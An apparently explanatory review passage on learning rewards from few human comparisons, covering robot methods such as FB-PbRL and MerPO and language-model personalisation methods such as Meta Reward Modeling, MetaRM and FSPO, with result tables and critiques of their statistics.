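Suppose B has just two numbers for the coffee robot, one for progress towards the table and one for spilled coffee. F predicts (9, 4) for rushing and (7, 0.5) for going carefully. With z = (1, 0), which rewards only progress, rushing is worth 9 and care 7. With z = (1, −1), which also penalises spills, rushing is worth 5 and care 6.5. Once F and B exist, a new reward therefore needs only a new z. (The numbers in a trained network have no such tidy meanings.)

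During pretraining, the program draws many values of z, half at random and half from recorded states, and trains the policy for each. The earlier tasks are therefore invented rewards, which take no human effort. F resembles a dynamics model, but it predicts long-run totals instead of the next state, so it can't generate clips for a person to compare.

The method then fits z to the preference comparisons. A segment's score is the cosine similarity between z and the average of B along the segment, and the Bradley–Terry model converts two segments' scores into the probability that one is preferred. Fitting z involves only 50 or 100 numbers, far fewer than the weights of an ordinary reward model. Because cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, the predicted probability never exceeds 88%, which limits the effect of one wrong label.

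Lopsided comparisons remain a problem, and the paper's bound on the shortfall gets worse when the compared segments hardly differ in some direction of z.

The search can stop there, with F, B and the policy unchanged. The full method then fine-tunes all three along with z, using the comparisons and the recordings.

### Results with 2,000 comparisons and with 200

The main tests used 5 million recorded transitions per robot, collected by a program that sought out unfamiliar states. Imitating such recordings does not teach a robot the tasks, so the survival instinct should contribute little. A program used the true reward to label 2,000 pairs per task. Each cell in the table is an average over four tasks, each with a perfect score of about 1,000. The last column shows results with z computed from the true rewards of 10,000 transitions, without fine-tuning.

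| Robot | OPRL | FB-PbRL, search only | FB-PbRL, fine-tuned | Same pretraining, z from true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 276 | 424 | 622 | 386 |
| Two-legged walker | 254 | 533 | 763 | 720 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 663 | 847 | 562 |
| Ball in a maze | 338 | 69 | 571 | 399 |

(The search-only figure for the cheetah comes from the four individual scores, because the average printed in the paper, 345, does not match them.)

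Choosing a pretrained policy without fine-tuning it beat OPRL on the three walking and running robots but failed in the maze. Fine-tuning added between 180 and 500 points, which accounts for most of FB-PbRL's advantage on the four-legged robot and all of it in the maze. Fine-tuning takes about ten hours per task, during which the person has nothing to look at.

The fine-tuned version also beat the policies in the last column on average, but those policies had no fine-tuning, so this does not show that comparisons are more informative than rewards.

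Yang and colleagues also fitted an ordinary reward model to the comparisons and fine-tuned the pretrained networks with it. This variant scored 537 on the cheetah and 714 on the four-legged robot, below the full method but above OPRL, so both pretraining and using the comparisons directly seem to help.

FB-PbRL's performance fell slowly as the number of labels decreased. On the four-legged robot, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by about 10%, and FB-PbRL stayed ahead of OPRL and of the best method that used true rewards. On the walker, it dropped slightly below the best true-reward method when it had fewer than 500 comparisons. With few labels, scores also tended to decline late in training, and someone without access to the true reward would have trouble knowing when to stop training.

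FB-PbRL's two hundred answers are still twenty times as many as ANOLE's ten. FB-PbRL has a much larger variety of behaviour to choose from, and ten binary answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, even if all are correct.

The experiments with human labels used the smallest budgets. With 200 human comparisons of a robot arm pressing a button, FB-PbRL succeeded 71% of the time, and LiRE, an offline method that learns from ranked lists, succeeded 70% of the time. On two sets of recordings of a robot hand turning a pen, each with 100 human comparisons, FB-PbRL scored 70 on the first and 89 on the second. DPPO, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, scored 76 and 75.

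The pen scores are weak evidence about learning from 100 labels. When Yang and colleagues checked the human answers against the true reward, 60% contradicted it on one set of recordings and 55% on the other, which is worse than the 50% expected from random answers. Policies that score well after training with such labels probably do so because of the recordings, which came from human demonstrations and from a policy trained to imitate them. For this task, the researchers had also added a term that makes the policy imitate the recordings. They attribute the limits of their results to the noisy labels, but they report no run without labels, which would show whether the labels helped at all.

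### Adding a dynamics model or staying offline (MerPO and PDOA)

FB-PbRL combines recordings with comparisons and a kind of meta-learning, but it has no dynamics model. MerPO, introduced in *Model-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Regularization* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2022), learns a dynamics model but uses no comparisons. It trains on recordings of many tasks that may differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards. It learns a dynamics model shared across these tasks, then fits a copy to the recordings of each new task, with a penalty for moving far from the shared weights.

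It also learns a *meta-policy*, a general policy that guides learning on each task. For a new task, MerPO maximises

estimated value − λ × (α × distance from the recorded policy + (1 − α) × distance from the meta-policy)

The distances measure how differently two policies act, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative influence of the recorded policy and the meta-policy. With good recordings of a two-legged walker, Lin and colleagues found that following only the meta-policy (α = 0) made test performance fall as meta-training went on. A poor meta-policy led to poor policies for the individual tasks, which made the next meta-policy worse, and there was no new experience to correct it. Lin and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a suitable α gives a policy that with high probability improves on both the recorded policy and the meta-policy.

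MerPO needs a reward with every recorded transition. Other offline meta-learning methods use similar data. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction* (2026), for example, describes a setting in which the system infers the task variable from a small recorded dataset of the new task, not from comparisons. A reward model fitted to a few comparisons could fill in the missing rewards, as in OPRL, but MerPO's guarantee does not account for errors in that model.

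*An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents PDOA (Preference Distribution Offline Adaptation), which uses demonstrations to infer what a person wants. It assumes that the possible objectives are known, such as speed and low energy use for a car, but their relative weights are not. PDOA trains one policy that takes the weights as an input. From the demonstrations, it estimates a probability distribution over the weights, favouring those under which the policy would have chosen the demonstrated actions and the value estimates fit the demonstrated rewards.

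The distribution also lets PDOA err on the side of safety when the person's preferences are uncertain, much as MOPO's penalty guards against errors in the simulator. For the weight on a safety objective, PDOA uses the average of the upper part of the distribution instead of the overall mean μ. If μ = 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1, averaging over the upper half raises the weight from 0.30 to 0.38. This increase shrinks as more demonstrations narrow the distribution.

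In simulated tests with two competing objectives, PDOA did about as well as methods given the true weights. It still produced varied and mostly safe behaviour from 16 demonstrated transitions. Comparisons could in principle update the same distribution, since the Bradley–Terry model gives the chance of each answer under any set of weights. The person would then not need to supply good examples, but Lin and colleagues did not test this approach.

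The table shows which components each system has. It includes PrefO2O, Wang and colleagues' method that carries comparisons over from earlier tasks, because PrefO2O is the most recent system.

| System | Learns the new task without acting | Dynamics model | Earlier tasks | What specifies the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-OPRL | yes | yes | none | comparisons |
| MerPO | yes | yes | recorded, with rewards | recorded rewards |
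| PDOA | yes | no | many weightings of known objectives | demonstrations |
| ANOLE | yes | no | practised in the environment | comparisons |
| FB-PbRL | yes | no | invented rewards | comparisons |
| PrefO2O | no | no | recorded, with comparisons | nothing |

None of these systems combines offline data, a dynamics model, meta-learning and comparisons on the new task. There may be no published system that does, although one could easily have been overlooked. A natural design would ask a person to compare trajectories from MerPO's adapted simulator, then use the answers to choose among candidate tasks, as ANOLE does. Ren and colleagues suggest adding inference about the dynamics to ANOLE, and point out that this would require studying how people judge clips that contain impossible events.

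### When the wanted task is outside the trained family

All these methods assume that the new task resembles the training tasks. ANOLE draws its candidates only from the regions of z that the training tasks occupy, because the policy's behaviour elsewhere is unpredictable. If a robot has trained only to run in different directions and the person wants it to jump, ANOLE will pick whichever direction best fits the person's answers. More questions won't help, since jumping is not among the candidates. ANOLE also assumes that only the reward changes, so it has no way to adapt if the robot's leg is heavier than it was in training.

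The mismatch counts are a poor way to detect that the wanted task is missing from the candidates. Suppose the wanted task is so different from the candidates that each one has a 50% chance of predicting each answer correctly, independently of the others. After ten questions, each candidate has a 5.5% chance of having two mismatches or fewer, and the chance that at least one of the 18 does is 64%. That chance is 88% if the wanted task is among the candidates and 20% of the answers are wrong. A good match after ten questions is therefore weak evidence that the system has the right task, and the person would have to watch the chosen policy to find out.

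FB-PbRL has a broader family because z can represent any weighted sum of the numbers in B, but the recordings still limit what its policies can do. In the maze, the ball had to reach the centre of one of four rooms. The recordings started in the top-left room and rarely reached the bottom-right one. With 2,000 comparisons and fine-tuning, FB-PbRL scored 927 for the top-left room and 6 for the bottom-right room, where OPRL scored 53.

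Yang and colleagues had checked that B could represent the reward for each room, and the bottom-right room had the smallest error of all 16 tasks. That is weak evidence, because a model that always predicts zero would also have a small error if nearly every recorded transition has a reward of zero. The recordings were still of some use for this room, since the same kind of pretraining reached 236 on it with the true rewards, though results varied widely between runs. Comparisons evidently made a poorly covered goal even harder to find, since most pairs of random segments never come near it.

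## Adapting a language reward model to a new person (Meta Reward Modeling)

The systems described so far mostly adapt to a new robot task, whereas a reward model for a language model more often has to adapt to a new person. Here the language model is the policy, its behaviour is a written answer, and a comparison records which of two answers to the same prompt a person thinks is better. Two people can choose differently from the same pair, so a developer has to decide whether to train one reward model for everyone or a separate one for each person.

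### One reward model or many

A single reward model averages the preferences of users who disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. Their labels push the scores in opposite directions, so the model scores both answers about equally and satisfies neither user. If 70% of people prefer the formal answer, the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and a language model trained on that reward will write formally for everyone. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) compares this to assuming a single user with the population's average preferences.

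Training a separate reward model for each person avoids the averaging but leaves each model with too little data. Suppose someone has made five comparisons, and the model can use 1,000 irrelevant features, such as whether an answer opens with a question. If each feature is equally likely to favour either answer, it has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five choices. About 31 features would match by chance, and the five comparisons aren't enough to distinguish them from the person's real reasons.

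*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) compares one reward model for everyone and a separate model for each person with a compromise called PReF. In PReF, each person's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared base rewards. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF was 10% to 15% better than the shared model at telling preferred responses from rejected ones. Separate models did poorly and needed about 25 times as many answers to match PReF. Most of these labels came from language models playing the role of users.

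Separate models do much better with plenty of data. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and found that separate models were a strong baseline. The best method, which combines shared and personal parts, beat them by at most 6%. But one of these datasets had 179,000 samples from only five annotators.

The possible gain also depends on how much people disagree. Those five annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts, and on 49% of the pairs at least one dissented. Even so, each annotator agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time. These figures slightly overstate agreement if each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority. People are also inconsistent in their own choices, which limits how accurate even a perfect personal model could be.

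### Learning where the weights should start

Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *One Adapts to Any*, uses the same kind of weighted sum as PReF and treats each person as a task for MAML:

reward for person i = wᵢ₁ × φ₁(prompt, answer) + wᵢ₂ × φ₂(prompt, answer)

The base rewards φ₁ and φ₂ are the same for everyone, and only the weights w adapt to a person. The base rewards take their input from Skywork-Reward, a general reward model with 8 billion parameters, already trained on other comparisons.

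Suppose φ₁ rewards detail and φ₂ rewards brevity, and both weights start at 0.5. One answer scores 1 point higher on detail and 1 point lower on brevity than another, so the model gives it a 50% chance of being preferred. If the person chooses it, a gradient step of size 1 changes the weights to 1 and 0, and the predicted chance rises to 73%. The same step raises the scores of detailed answers to every other prompt. (Trained base rewards need not have such clear meanings.)

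During training, MRM uses 10% of a person's comparisons to adapt the weights and the other 90% to test them. MAML's outer update then changes both the base rewards and the starting weights.

This outer update gives extra weight to people whose preferences are hard to fit. It multiplies each person's test loss by

1 / (1 + exp(−(loss − τ) / γ))

Here τ is a threshold that separates the half of the batch with higher losses from the rest, and γ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the weighting changes around it. Each batch has two people. If their losses are 0.9 and 0.5 and τ is halfway between, at 0.7, the multipliers are 0.60 and 0.40. The formula doesn't distinguish between people whose losses are high because they have unusual tastes and those whose losses are high because they answer carelessly.

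Adapting to a new person takes one or a few gradient steps, and the program then has to store only two weights for that person. MRM had fewer trainable parameters than any method Cai and colleagues compared it with. Training it takes more computation than training an ordinary reward model because of the two nested updates, but the extra computation isn't repeated for each new person.

### Accuracy for new people

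Cai and colleagues used human labels from two existing datasets. The first, PRISM, contains conversations with language models, and the experiments used 1,287 of its participants, who averaged six conversations each. The second contains comparisons of Reddit summaries by 40 annotators. In both datasets, half of the people were "seen" in training and the rest were "unseen". For the summaries, each seen annotator contributed 100 comparisons, for a total of 2,000 source labels, and each unseen annotator contributed 50 target labels. For PRISM, the target labels came from half of a person's conversations, or about three.

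The table shows the percentage of held-out comparisons that each method predicted correctly, averaged over 20 random splits of the people. Every row uses the first version of Skywork-Reward except SynthesizeMe, which uses a language model of the same size.

| Method | What adapts to the person | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | Summaries, seen | Summaries, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, unchanged | nothing | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
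| One shared reward model | nothing | 64.3 | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| GPO | earlier comparisons as input | 64.2 | 64.2 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| VPL | a vector computed from earlier comparisons | 64.6 | 64.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| PAL | a mixture of typical users | 61.7 | 61.4 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| LoRe | weights on shared base rewards | 63.0 | 63.1 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | a written description of the person | 64.3 | 64.5 | 68.2 | 68.0 |
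| MRM | weights on shared base rewards | 64.8 | 64.9 | 68.7 | 69.0 |

MRM was the most accurate method in every column, but for unseen people it beat the shared model by only 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on the summaries. With 150 comparisons per seen annotator, the gain was 1.3 points. Cai and colleagues report 65.2% and 69.6% for unseen people with a newer version of Skywork-Reward. They did not train the shared model on that version, so some of the extra gain may come from the better starting model.

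It is unclear how much of this small gain comes from personal weights. With only one base reward, a person's weight multiplies every score by the same number, so it can't change which of two answers scores higher unless it turns negative. MRM with one base reward therefore ranks answers almost exactly as a shared model would. Cai and colleagues found that using two base rewards instead of one improved accuracy only slightly, and that adding more made no noticeable difference.

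The personal update may also have allowed the weights to take only a few values. The paper describes the update as an ordinary gradient step but reports using Adam, whose first step moves every weight by about the same amount, regardless of the gradient's size. If each person got a single Adam step with the optimizer's state reset, each of the two weights could only go up or down by a fixed amount, so each person would get one of four possible reward models.

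In ablations on PRISM, accuracy for unseen people fell from 64.9% to 63.1% when Cai and colleagues trained each person's weights without meta-learning, to 63.8% when they replaced the base rewards with a single network that adapted as a whole, and to 64.5% when they removed the extra weight on hard-to-fit people. None of these ablations used the learned starting weights without a personal update, a comparison that would have measured the benefit of adaptation directly.

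Cai and colleagues also report that MRM helps the people it serves worst. On PRISM, its accuracy was 37.9% for the worst-served tenth of unseen people, 43.9% for the worst fifth and 53.2% for the worst half. If everyone's true accuracy were 65% and each person had ten test comparisons, chance alone would produce averages of about 37%, 44% and 53% for these groups. The low scores therefore aren't evidence that some people are harder to fit than others. The extra weight on hard-to-fit people raised accuracy for the worst tenth by 0.7 points, less than the standard deviation between splits.

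Disagreement between people also can't explain most of the remaining errors on the summaries. If annotators agree with the majority as often as the five annotators Dong and colleagues studied, a shared model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right more than 80% of the time, compared with 69% for MRM. A better shared model could therefore help more than personal weights.

### When the answers drift (MetaRM)

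MetaRM has a similar name but adapts a reward model to a changing language model instead of a new person. As training changes the language model, its answers become less like those in the reward model's training data. *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the reward model then scores the two answers in many pairs nearly the same, so it provides little guidance about which is better.

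Collecting new comparisons after each round of training would help, but it is slow and expensive. MetaRM instead uses unlabelled answers from the current language model together with the original comparisons:

1. The language model writes five answers to each prompt.
2. The program measures how far apart the reward model scores them, and takes a trial step that widens the gaps: θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ).
3. Using the trial weights θ′, it computes the Bradley–Terry loss L on a batch of the original comparisons.
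4. It uses the gradient of that loss to update the original weights, θ ← θ − α∇L(θ′), and discards the trial weights.

Here θ stands for the reward model's weights, and η and α are step sizes. J is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt:

J = (2/k²) × Σ σ(|rᵢ − rⱼ|)

The r's are the scores of the k answers and σ is the logistic function. With five answers, J is 0.4 if all the scores are equal and approaches 0.8 as they move apart. This increase doesn't depend on which answers score higher, so the reward model learns what people prefer only from the original comparisons.

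Dou and colleagues argue that the procedure learns more from comparisons that also help to separate the new answers, but in a simple case it gives more weight to comparisons that contradict the separation. Let the reward be *w* · *x* with *w* = 0.5, and suppose the trial step widens the gaps between rewards by raising *w* to 1. If the preferred answer's *x* is higher by 1, the size of the comparison's gradient with respect to *w* falls from 0.38 to 0.27. If it is lower by 1, the size rises from 0.62 to 0.73. This weighting could still be useful, because it discourages the reward model from separating answers in ways that contradict people's choices.

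In the experiments, a language model with 7 billion parameters went through several rounds of reinforcement learning, and MetaRM updated the reward model for each round. The table shows how often judges preferred the trained model's answers, followed by how often they preferred those of the model before reinforcement learning. The remaining comparisons were ties. GPT-4 judged every column except the last.

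| Task | Round 1 | Best round | Following round | Best round, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 44%, 12% | 69%, 3% (round 3) | 64%, 5% | 72%, 6% |
| Helpful answers | 39%, 9% | 73%, 4% (round 3) | 67%, 6% | 69%, 2% |
| Summaries | 51%, 38% | 78%, 17% (round 4) | 72%, 20% | 77%, 16% |

The answers stopped improving after three or four rounds, then got worse on every task in the next round. Like LEASE's pseudo-labels, the wider gaps add no new information about what people want.

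After their best round of training, the MetaRM models also beat a language model trained with ordinary PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Human judges preferred MetaRM's harmless answers 58% to 18%, its helpful answers 67% to 5% and its summaries 54% to 27%. Each comparison used only 100 prompts, and choosing the best round on such a small test favours MetaRM. If ordinary PPO had only one round of training, MetaRM's extra rounds may also explain part of the improvement.

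Dou and colleagues also tested MetaRM on prompts from a different source, again without labelling any new answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, MetaRM's answers beat those from ordinary PPO by 39% to 18% for helpfulness and 40% to 26% for harmlessness.

MetaRM needs no target labels, but it is not a way to learn from few comparisons, since its dialogue experiments used 161,000 human comparisons as source data.

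### From pairwise accuracy to better answers

MetaRM's reward models were about as accurate on held-out comparisons as an ordinary reward model, yet the language models trained on them gave better answers. Reward models with similar accuracy can therefore differ in how well they train a language model, and a more accurate one can fail to improve the answers. This matters for MRM because Cai and colleagues measured only accuracy and did not use the adapted rewards to train a language model or generate text.

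Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested the link for several other personal reward models, including LoRe. They used *reward-guided decoding*, which scores the language model's likely next words by combining their probability with the personal reward, and uses that score to choose one. They first checked how often this score ranked a person's preferred answer above the rejected one.

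On Reddit summaries, when two methods were compared, the one with the more accurate reward model also had the more accurate combined score only 54% to 66% of the time, ignoring ties (Kendall's τ between 0.08 and 0.31). Chance would be 50%. On PRISM, every personal reward model was less accurate (53% to 74%) than a shared one (78%), but one of the personal models, VPL, had the most accurate combined score.

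Rezk and colleagues then had language models write titles for research abstracts and measured the overlap with the researchers' own titles. Two versions of LoRe had reward accuracies of 66% and 85%, and titles guided by the less accurate one tended to be closer to the originals. Using each reward model to score the text it had guided gave misleading results. One shared reward model scored its guided text higher than unguided text 99.9% of the time, although the guided titles were hardly any closer to the researchers' own. For language models with at least 3 billion parameters, including examples of the person's preferences in the prompt worked better than using any of the reward models.

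These results are a serious warning, but they aren't conclusive about MRM, which Rezk and colleagues did not test. Guiding a language model word by word is also a demanding use of a reward model trained on complete answers. Overlap with a researcher's own title is a crude measure of satisfaction, since the researcher might have liked a different title just as much.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested two other uses of a reward model, picking the best of 16 answers and training a language model with PPO. Reward models' accuracy on personal comparisons from PRISM barely predicted the quality of the results, with rank correlations of 0.09 and 0.14. Accuracy on the paper's own benchmark had correlations of 0.26 and 0.37, which Ma and colleagues present as evidence that the benchmark predicts performance well. But they calculated these correlations from only six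 reward models, and with so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The six were also general reward models that had not been adapted to individual people.

The best evidence that an adapted reward can serve a person better comes from Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of answers, and PReF estimated their weights from these choices. They then judged 15 more pairs without knowing that the purpose had changed. Each of these pairs contained GPT-4o's default answer and a version adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

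This is encouraging for MRM, which uses the same kind of weighted sum. However, the experiment did not include answers adapted to a different volunteer, so the volunteers may have preferred the adapted answers partly because of changes that most people would like. *P-GenRM* (2026) goes further by training language models on personalised rewards and reports a statistically significant advantage, but the judges were other language models.

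Adapting a reward model to one person can also make it worse in ways that the person's own comparisons don't reveal. Dong and colleagues found that personalisation lowered performance on general tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in MRM keeps a personal reward within safety limits common to all users, and suggest combining it with a shared safety model.

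## Adapting a language model from examples in its context (FSPO)

Meta Reward Modeling takes a gradient step for each new person and stores the resulting weights. A language model can also adapt without changing its weights. If its prompt contains a few of a person's past choices followed by a new question, the model can use those choices to shape its answer. This ability is called *in-context learning*. Suppose someone chose taking the children to a museum over a bar crawl, and now asks for a five-day trip to Mexico. A model that uses this choice will suggest a family resort instead of Cancún's nightlife.

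Ordinary language models can adapt to examples in their context to some extent, but they aren't trained specifically for it. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) proposed such training in *FSPO* (Few-Shot Preference Optimization). A conference version (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the main method and adds experiments, including a larger human study. Both papers train a model with 3 billion parameters on comparisons by synthetic people, then test it on real people.

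### Practising on one person at a time

FSPO treats each person as a task, as MRM does, but the adaptation happens while the model processes its prompt. Training repeats three steps:

1. The program picks a synthetic person and puts a few of their comparisons in the prompt, usually four or eight.
2. It adds the question from another of that person's comparisons, without the person's choice.
3. It trains the model to make the preferred answer to that question more probable than the rejected one.

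People differ in which answer they prefer to the same question, so the model can do well only by using the examples. No separate reward model is necessary, because the language model's own probabilities provide the scores. Let π be the model in training and π₀ a reference copy that has already learned to imitate preferred answers. The margin between the two answers is

h = ln(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − ln(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))

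where every probability depends on the question and the examples. Singh and colleagues mainly use a loss called IPO:

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of h = 5. If the reference copy gives both answers equal probability, training therefore pushes the model toward making the preferred answer e⁵, or about 150, times as probable as the other. The loss is the same at a margin of 7 as at 3, so one comparison can't push the probabilities apart indefinitely, as it can with the cross-entropy loss. The choice of loss made little difference in practice. On the largest task, FSPO scored 82.6% with IPO and 81.3% with DPO, which applies the cross-entropy loss to the same margin.

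### Inventing 1,500 people

This training needs comparisons from many people, each with enough answers to provide both examples and tests. Singh and colleagues generated 1.378 million comparisons with language models. At one minute each, people would need about 23,000 hours to label that many. For the task called Roleplay, which covers everyday questions and recommendations, the process works as follows:

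1. The program combines an age, a gender and a region, and a language model writes 30 short descriptions of people for each combination.
2. GPT-4o writes questions. Anyone might ask some of them, while others belong to a group, such as questions about retirement for older people.
3. A language model lists several viewpoints on each question, and models of different sizes write an answer from each viewpoint.
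4. A labelling model decides which of two answers the described person would prefer. If the description doesn't settle the matter, the labelling model picks one at random and adds a sentence to the description that would justify the choice.
5. The labelling model then judges all the pairs again from the completed description. It sees each pair in both orders, and the program discards pairs where the order changes the choice.

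The viewpoints make the answers more varied. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the answers had an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical in meaning. Using viewpoints and several models lowered this to 0.71. If all the answers are alike, a choice between them reveals little about the person, and a model trained on them will be unprepared for the range of real people's tastes. Singh and colleagues compare varying the answers to training robots in many randomised simulations so that reality looks like one more variation.

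The added sentences make each person's choices more consistent. Without them, a person might prefer vegan cakes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. With them, the labels' average entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, equivalent to the labelling model making the same choice 97% of the time instead of 66%. If people chose inconsistently, the model being trained would gain little by learning from the examples. For example, suppose half of the people like quiet evenings, half like lively ones, and each chooses according to type with probability c. After one quiet choice, the next will also be quiet with probability c² + (1 − c)², which is 55% for c = 0.66 and 94% for c = 0.97.

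Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when synthetic people disagreed too much with each other, so that what the model learned about one person would help with another.

### Describing the person first

In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the person from the examples, then answers the question using both the description and the examples. To train the model to write descriptions, the program samples several and treats the one closest in meaning to the true description as preferred. A developer can store the description and reuse it. This saves computing time if the description can replace the examples, because eight comparisons, each with two 200-word answers, add 3,200 words to every prompt.

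These descriptions can be rough. In one published example, the true description is of a 53-year-old travel blogger who values long-term financial security and likes dark humour, but the model generated a description of someone thoughtful and nature-loving who puts human connection above material wealth. This left out the travel writing and the humour, and arguably got the attitude to money wrong, although the model's suggestion to volunteer in a community garden would suit many people.

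### The 87% win rate

Singh and colleagues tested FSPO on three kinds of task. In Reviews, the model writes about films and books in a positive, negative, short or long style, or in a combination it has not practised. In ELIX, it explains a topic at the right level for the reader. One version has readers at five levels of education, and the other has 550 people who each know more about some subjects than others. Roleplay uses the 1,500 invented people. The table shows how often GPT-4o, given the person's true description, preferred each method's answers to those of the original model.

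| Method | Reviews, practised styles | Reviews, new combinations | ELIX, five levels | ELIX, 550 people | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 69.1 | 59.1 | 92.4 | 81.4 | 63.2 |
| Training to imitate preferred answers | 65.6 | 70.7 | 91.2 | 82.9 | 62.8 |
| FSPO | 80.4 | 73.6 | 97.8 | 91.8 | 82.6 |
| FSPO with description | 92.3 | 84.6 | – | – | 90.3 |

The abstract's 87% is an average over these tasks. Neither version shows the calculation, but the five scores in the 2025 version average 86.8% if Roleplay includes the description step.

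FSPO clearly beat the other ways of using examples. With the description step, its win rate came within a percentage point of the 90.9% that the original model reached when given the person's true description. But GPT-4o judged the answers using the same procedure that labelled the training data, so the win rates show that FSPO learned to predict how a language model would label such people's preferences.

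Much of the gain on Roleplay also came without personalization. A model trained with IPO on everyone's comparisons, with no examples in its prompt, won 72.4% of the time. FSPO won 65.7% with one example, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. On these figures, FSPO beat the impersonal model only with eight examples. More training data generally helped too. Singh and colleagues describe the improvement as steady, but the win rate dipped slightly, from 70.1% with a tenth of the comparisons to 69.5% with a quarter.

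### 72% or 70% with real people

For the human study, Singh and colleagues used Prolific, a website for research participants, to recruit people evenly divided by gender and continent. Each person compared nine pairs of answers, which became the examples in the prompt. They then chose between a personalised and an unpersonalised answer to each of 11 new questions. The researchers matched the answers for length, format and number of viewpoints, since people might otherwise prefer an answer just for being longer or tidier.

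| Version | Participants | Wins against original model | Wins against imitation-trained model | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 25 | 71.2% | 72.3% | 72% |
| 2026 | 50 | 68.2% ± 1.93 | 72.3% ± 1.34 | 70% |

The headline win rate fell from 72% to 70% because the later version has twice as many participants and a lower win rate against the original model. Neither version explains how its headline figure was calculated, but the win rates against the original and imitation-trained models average 71.75% in the 2025 version and 70.25% in the 2026 version, which round to the headline figures. The drop could easily be due to chance. Oddly, the win rate against the imitation-trained model stayed at exactly 72.3%, and the later version doesn't report whether the new participants took part in that comparison.

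The 2025 version gives no uncertainty for the win rates, and the 2026 version doesn't define its "±". Fifty people answering 11 questions each give 550 judgements. If these were split evenly between the two comparison systems, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 63% to 74% against the original model and 67% to 78% against the imitation-trained one. The paper's p-value of 5.65 × 10⁻⁹ is consistent with an even split, because a 68.2% win rate would produce it with about 250 judgements. The true intervals are probably somewhat wider, since one person's 11 answers are not independent.

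People evidently preferred FSPO's answers, but it is less clear that personalisation was the reason. The study didn't include the impersonal IPO model, which beat the original model 72.4% of the time with synthetic people. A similar general improvement could account for the whole 68.2% with real people. A comparison with answers adapted to a different participant would separate the two explanations, but the study, like the PReF experiment, didn't include one.

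In a test on human choices from PRISM, FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out choices, compared with 61.7% for IPO, the impersonal model. This is the best evidence that FSPO's examples help with real people, but 82.8% is surprisingly high. No method exceeded about 65% in Cai and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset. Singh and colleagues don't report how many examples they used, how they divided the data, or whether the model trained on PRISM itself. Prediction would have been much easier if comparisons from the same conversation appeared in both the examples and the test.

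### What invented people may leave out

FSPO needs only nine target labels because a language model has already supplied more than a million source labels, which reflect that model's assumptions about people. One initial description is of a 22-year-old woman from Asia who enjoys local festivals, often in traditional dress. A model trained on many such people might learn to rely too heavily on age and region when predicting taste. The human study could hide this problem because the researchers used each participant's age group, continent and gender to select the questions.

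Singh and colleagues reply that the random choices in the fourth step can produce any pattern of preferences, including ones a language model would not expect. This should weaken stereotypes, but it also makes someone's taste in cakes independent of their taste in holidays unless the description connects them. Real people's tastes may be connected in ways the description does not capture. Discarding data with too much disagreement could also remove the unusual people whom a personalised model ought to help most.

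Singh and colleagues also chose harmless questions, such as how to spend a weekend, and avoided questions about political or moral values, where a personalised model might reinforce a person's biases. Their results with human participants therefore don't show whether FSPO would work or be safe on political or moral questions.

Independent replications of the human study are hard to find. *POPI* (2025) uses tasks with the same three names and four or eight comparisons per person, but measures success on existing preference labels. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026) includes FSPO as a baseline but also updates the weights for each user, which the original method does not do. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) argues for further training the reward model on a person's comparisons at the time of use, but it too tests with simulated users,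 with four comparisons each.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) trained an assistant on synthetic people and then tested it on real participants. It concludes that such training can identify the ways people's preferences commonly differ, but can't fully determine what each person wants. For example, the training might show that people differ in how often they want reminders without showing how often a particular user wants them.

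*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) used earlier choices by real people to predict which interface designs 20 new users would prefer. A few comparisons from each new user improved the predictions only modestly, because the preferences that earlier users shared already predicted the new users' choices well.

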